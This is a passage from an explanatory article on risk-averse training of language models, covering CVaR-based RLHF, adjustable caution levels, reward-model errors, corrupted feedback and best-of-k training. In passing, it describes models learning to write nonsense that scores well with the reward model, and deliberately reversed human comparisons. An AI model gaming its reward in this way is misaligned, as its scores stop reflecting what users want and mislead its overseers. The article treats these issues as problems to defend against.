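A maximum failure rate is easier to put in a contract. If at most 10% of jobs may take longer than an hour, the steady agent qualifies and the fast one doesn't. But the limit doesn't show how much average speed people would give up for predictability. It would rule out an agent that was late 11% of the time even if it was twice as fast on average, and an agent gains nothing by cutting its rate from 10% to 1%. Like the consultancy's floor on report scores, the limit also doesn't account for how bad the failures are.

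Users could instead choose from a menu of modes, such as fast, balanced and steady. Clatterbuck and colleagues outline a version that starts by having users rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, then sorts them into five groups. A travel assistant would get the most cautious group to the airport six hours before an international flight, the middle group three hours before and the boldest one hour before.

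A menu loses precision, because someone who wants four and a half hours has to settle for a neighbouring option. A general score can also put a person in the wrong group for a particular task, so users need a way to change modes. If the modes have different prices, each change gives the developer evidence from a real choice.

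## How models are trained to avoid bad outcomes

A developer who knows how much average performance users would give up for less variable results can train a model to make that trade. Most language model training optimizes only average performance. The simplest alternative is to discard the best results in each round and train on the rest.

Both approaches usually build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a model to imitate good responses. People then compare pairs of responses, and the developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that scores responses by how much people would like them. Finally, the language model responds to many prompts, and training makes its high-scoring responses more likely. Because a model can learn to write nonsense that happens to score well, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model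 they started with:

adjusted score = score − β × ln(probability of the response now / its probability under the starting model)

Training raises the average adjusted score, so it is risk-neutral about that score.

### Training on the worst responses

Chaudhary and colleagues replace the average with CVaR, the average within the worst share of cases. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw 128 prompts and have the model write one response to each.
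2. Score the responses with the reward model.
3. Keep only the lowest-scoring share.
4. Update the model on those responses, making the ones that did better than expected more likely and the others less likely.

The share of responses used shrinks as training goes on. In a task about film reviews, training uses all 128 responses for the first 30 of 194 rounds. The share then falls steadily to 40%, or 52 responses, by round 185. For Wikipedia comments, the final share is 20%, or 26 responses. The gradual start gives the model successes to learn from before training concentrates on its failures. For the same reason, Chaudhary and colleagues begin with a model they have already trained on positive or non-toxic text.

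They tested the method on GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), both tiny by current standards. One task was to complete a film review so that it sounded positive. The other two were to continue Wikipedia comments and web text without being toxic. The table shows GPT-2's average scores on the hardest prompts, such as reviews with hostile openings, and higher scores are better. DExperts uses two auxiliary models to steer a model as it writes, and Quark trains a model to unlearn unwanted behaviour.

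| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia comments | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| GPT-2 with an instruction to be positive or non-toxic | −2.60 | 0.64 | 1.66 |
| DExperts | −2.64 | 0.42 | 1.59 |
| Training on good text only | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Quark | −2.01 | 1.52 | 2.59 |
| Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

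Risk-averse training did best on all three tasks. Chaudhary and colleagues ran it and ordinary RLHF three times each. Its gains over ordinary RLHF were at least five times their standard errors on the two toxicity tasks, but only about twice the standard error on film reviews, so the film-review gain could partly be luck.

The average score across all prompts rose from 4.29 to 4.58 for GPT-2 on web text and from 1.01 to 1.24 for GPT-J on film reviews, with one training run each. This can't be a general rule, because under the same constraints no method can achieve a higher average than the best that training for the average can achieve. Ordinary RLHF must have either fallen short of the highest average it could reach or stayed closer to the starting model.

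Some evidence supports the second explanation. Risk-averse training raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 4% to 7%. On film reviews, cutting the final share from 40% to 20% raised the average score from 1.57 to 1.76 but also raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. Part of the improvement may therefore come from letting the model drift further, which ordinary RLHF could also do with a smaller penalty. A fairer test would compare the two methods at equal drift.

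### One model for several levels of caution

A developer who uses this method has to choose the share before training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes the share, α, as an input, so users can change it later. Instead of discarding good responses, they use Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR. A small network predicts a threshold for each prompt and each α, and training replaces every adjusted score with

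threshold − (1/α) × max(threshold − adjusted score, 0)

With a threshold of 50 and α = 0.2, scores of 60 and 90 both count as 50, while a score of 40 counts as 0. Good responses still contribute to training, but making them better doesn't increase the reward.

The adjustable model has five small sets of extra parameters, which it mixes in proportions that depend on α. They add about 1% to the size of a model with 70 million parameters and 8% to its training time. Liu and colleagues trained it at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested it at the levels in between. They compared it with separate models trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' method. The table gives results on a safety task and on film reviews, and higher scores are again better.

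| Model | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| A separate model for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On the safety task, training on the worst 10% gave better results at both levels. On film reviews, the more cautious model scored 0.37 higher on the worst fifth of responses but 0.10 lower on the worst 80%. The review scores had standard deviations of about 0.25 across five training runs, so the loss of 0.10 could be due to chance. The untrained model scored 0.52 on the worst fifth of reviews, which suggests that training for something close to the average made the worst responses worse.

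The adjustable model came close to the separate ones at every level. Liu and colleagues used another language model to judge the responses, and it rated those of the separate models better in 49% to 56% of comparisons.

The paper also proves two main results about the method. Under certain assumptions, training converges to a point where small changes to the model no longer help. If the model does well at the levels it trained on, and these are close together, it also does well at the levels between them. Both theorems take the reward model's scores as given, so they can't show that users would like the responses.

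Liu and colleagues leave open how to choose α, but one way is to use a reliability ratio. If scores are normally distributed, CVaR equals the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation. That multiple is the reliability ratio, and it depends only on α, so α can be calculated from the ratio.

| Share used for training (α) | Implied reliability ratio |
|---|---|
| Worst 63% | 0.60 |
| Worst 50% | 0.80 |
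| Worst 40% | 0.97 |
| Worst 20% | 1.40 |
| Worst 10% | 1.75 |

A developer who accepted Scotland's official ratio of 0.8 would train on the worst half of responses. Training on the worst 20% implies a ratio well above 0.91, the median among the studies of travellers. This conversion between ratios and shares of responses works only if the scores are in units that users care about, and it changes with the shape of the distribution of scores.

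### Limiting drift instead of harm

Some methods called risk-averse limit how far training moves a model from its starting point, rather than limiting bad results for users. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, add a term that limits drift from the starting model at each token, the word or fragment of a word that a model writes in one step. They compare the trained model's probabilities with the starting model's at each token, use CVaR or a similar measure to give the largest departures extra weight, and add up the results over the response.

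This method risks moving the model so far from its starting point that it loses abilities it had. A penalty on drift is meant to prevent this, but if the starting model has a rare and dangerous behaviour, the penalty could help to preserve it.

In a test of general instructions, the better version of the method won 55.7% of comparisons after a correction for response length, while the best competing method won 53.0% and ordinary direct preference optimisation won 44.7%. The paper names two different opponents for this test, GPT-4 and a 12-billion-parameter version of the open model Pythia. The opponent was much more likely Pythia, since the trained models had at most 2.8 billion parameters. Win rates measure typical quality, so they don't show whether the worst responses improved.

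### Random failures and hard prompts

Chaudhary and colleagues take one response to each prompt, so the worst responses in a batch come largely from hard prompts. Liu and colleagues look for the worst among several responses to the same prompt. They describe Chaudhary and colleagues' earlier method as doing this too, but its algorithm pools responses to different prompts.

The two approaches target different parts of the variance:

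total variance = average variance within prompts + variance between prompt averages

Suppose Model P always scores 80 on half of its prompts and 40 on the other half, while Model Q scores 80 or 40 with equal probability on every prompt. Both average 60 with a variance of 400. In a large pooled batch, the worst half of responses average 40 for both models. If a developer instead averages the worst half of responses to each prompt (the CVaR) and then averages across prompts, P gets 60 and Q gets 40. For P, training on the worst responses to each prompt is the same as training for the average, because all the responses to a prompt score the same.

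Model Q already produces a good response half the time on every prompt, so training can make those responses more common. Model P never produces a good response to its hard prompts, so training has nothing to reinforce. The developer would have to teach P something new, for instance with worked examples, or have it warn users about those prompts.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests telling the cases apart by comparing success on one attempt with success on at least one of several. A large gap means the model can find solutions but doesn't find them consistently. With three attempts, the gap is 27 percentage points for Agent X, which succeeds at random 70% of the time, and zero for Agent Y, which always solves the same 70% of tasks. However, the gap doesn't predict or limit what further training could achieve.

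Most agents need both remedies. On GAIA, about half of GPT-5.5's variance came from chance differences between runs, and training for consistency wouldn't remove the other half.

Ordinary training can also neglect hard prompts. *POPE* (2026) describes how improvement on problems where the model already earns rewards hinders progress on new ones. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by how often the model currently solves them and shifts training towards the groups where the model does worst. It also sets how many attempts each group gets within a fixed computing budget. This method targets variation between prompts, so responses to the same prompt could still differ widely.

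### Too few failures, or too many

Training on only the worst 20% of responses discards four-fifths of the data. If harmful responses occur once in 1,000 prompts, 88% of batches of 128 contain none, and the worst 20% of responses in those batches are merely mediocre. Chaudhary and colleagues avoided this problem by making 30% of the training prompts in both toxicity tasks toxic. A developer can't do this without anticipating which prompts cause failures.

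Frequent failures cause a different problem, which *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls "blindness to success". Suppose a coding agent passes or fails each task, fails 30% of them, and trains on the worst 20% of its results. Those results are all failures, which score 0. In the standard form of this training, the size of each update depends on how far a score falls below the cut-off for the worst 20%. That cut-off is also 0, so the agent learns nothing, even though it succeeds on most tasks. The paper proves that the chance of escaping this state falls exponentially as the share of identical failures rises above the share used for training.

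Starting with the whole batch helps, but on pass-or-fail tasks the developer should also keep the share of runs it trains on above the agent's failure rate. Even then, there may be little reason to use CVaR for such tasks. With the share that high, CVaR rises whenever the overall success rate rises, so training on the tail has the same goal as training on the whole batch and only wastes data.

When results do come in degrees, developers can recover some of the discarded information. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combines a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one, so every result contributes to training. The method is meant for problems where an agent needs to be cautious only in some situations. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) also trains the model to raise the percentiles in the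 tail. CVaR is the average of those percentiles, so the goal stays the same, but good results now help reach it. Both papers report that their methods produced cautious behaviour in general reinforcement learning problems where other methods failed.

Long tasks can need much more training data if the agent applies CVaR at every step. In *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2023) construct a hard case in which each extra step multiplies the number of training episodes needed by about 1/α. At α = 0.2, ten steps would take around two million times as many episodes as one. The agent sees the result that matters only if it lands in the worst fifth of cases at one step after another, which almost never happens in training. Real tasks may be far easier, but the theorem shows that no method can learn quickly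 in every case.

### Errors that look like risk

A low score can mean that a response is bad or that the reward model has scored it wrongly. Suppose 5 responses in 100 are harmful, and the reward model gives low scores to 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. About 14 responses then get low scores, and two-thirds of those are harmless. If the developer trains on the lowest-scoring 14%, the training mostly changes harmless responses.

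Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analyse what happens if someone deliberately reverses some of the human comparisons. They prove an upper limit on how far the agent's total CVaR can fall short of the best possible. The part due to ordinary sampling error grows with 1/√α, and the part due to reversed comparisons grows with 1/α. At α = 0.2, these parts are about 2.2 and 5 times as large, respectively, as in training for the average.

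Their defence gives less weight to a comparison when existing data provide little information about the kind of result it concerns, because a false answer about such a result would do the most damage. The developer has to supply an upper limit on the number of false answers.

Ni and Lai tested the defence on a small simulated decision problem with nine options and four final outcomes, not on a language model. With 20 reversed comparisons in 6,000 rounds and α = 0.2, the total shortfall was about 2,600 to 2,700, compared with 5,400 to 5,500 for the same method without the weights. A third method, which treated every comparison as honest, sometimes did even better, so protecting against the worst attack can lower performance under milder ones. But with 80 reversed comparisons, the third method's range of plausible rewards excluded the true one in every trial.

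Another defence is to lower a response's score when that score is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes methods that train several reward models and use either the lowest score or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five reward models give a response scores of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 4. The average is 8, but the lowest score is 4, and the average minus half the variance is 6. A response that gets 7 from all five models has a lower average but scores higher under both methods.

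The second rule has the same form as the mean-variance rule for agents, but its variance is in the scores that different reward models give a single response. Collecting more human comparisons can reduce this variance without making the agent's results steadier. All five models might also agree on the score of each response from an agent whose quality varies widely.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds caution into a single reward model. It trains the reward model to predict human comparisons well while giving low scores to the responses a language model would choose to maximise its reward. The aim is to stop the language model from exploiting scores that are too high.

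Even accurate scores can measure something other than what users want. In one of Chaudhary and colleagues' examples, a reviewer has written that a film was awful and its plot stupid, and begun a sentence about the acting. After risk-averse training, the model continues that it "was fantastic and I loved". This response scores 0.69, compared with −1.50 after ordinary RLHF, but it is useless to someone who hated the film. A model that made every review equally cheerful would have no spread in its scores, but its usefulness would depend entirely on whether the user had liked the film.

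Liu and colleagues suggest a better test but have not yet run it. People would score several responses to each prompt, and researchers would average the worst scores.

### Training for the best of several attempts

Developers sometimes want more varied responses. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) points out that people often ask a model the same question several times and look for one response that works. Training can match this by rewarding a group of k attempts if at least one succeeds. When attempts are scored by degree, the reward can be the group's best score.

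The consultancy's three agents show how much this goal differs from avoiding bad results. Agent A scores 100 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, B always scores 85, and C scores 85 or 125 with equal probability.

| Agent | Average of the worse of two attempts | Average of one attempt | Average of the better of two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 90 | 99 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| C | 95 | 105 | 115 |

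The first column is the same as risk-weighted utility with r(p) = p², so a developer could train for that objective by scoring attempts in pairs and using the lower score in each pair as the reward.

For pass-or-fail tasks, a small increase in a task's success rate p raises the chance of at least one success in k attempts by

k × (1 − p)^(k − 1)

times as much. With k = 4, this weight is 2.9 for a task that the model solves 10% of the time and 0.004 for one it solves 90% of the time. Training therefore nearly ignores tasks that the model usually gets right and concentrates on those it rarely solves. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that this keeps the model's outputs varied and leads it to solve more problems.

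Rewarding attempts as a group also makes it harder to tell which attempt earned the reward. If four attempts score 90, 10, 10 and 10 and all of them receive the group's best score, training reinforces the three poor responses along with the good one. *RSPO* (2025) calls this "hitchhiking". *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) addresses a related problem, unstable training, by adjusting the rewards so that the values used to update the model average zero.

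This training can lower a model's success rate on a single attempt, as *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains. For example, an update might change the success rate from 90% to 70% on an easy task and from 10% to 15% on a hard one.

| Average over the two tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 50% | 42.5% |
| At least one success in four | 67% | 73% |
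| Four successes in four | 33% | 12% |

Training for the best of four attempts would favour this update, although it makes the model much worse for anyone who needs every run to work. If the developer rewarded groups only when all four attempts succeeded, the weights would be reversed, and training would concentrate on tasks the model already does well.

Rewarding the best attempt suits mathematical proofs, code with thorough tests, and brainstorming, where failed attempts do little harm and someone can pick out the good ones. It works poorly for an agent that issues refunds or deletes files, because each attempt takes effect at once. Training on the worst results suits that agent better, if some failures are much worse than others and the reward model can detect the worst ones. A developer might also reward the best attempts while the model is still finding solutions, then train on the worst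 results so that it produces those solutions reliably.
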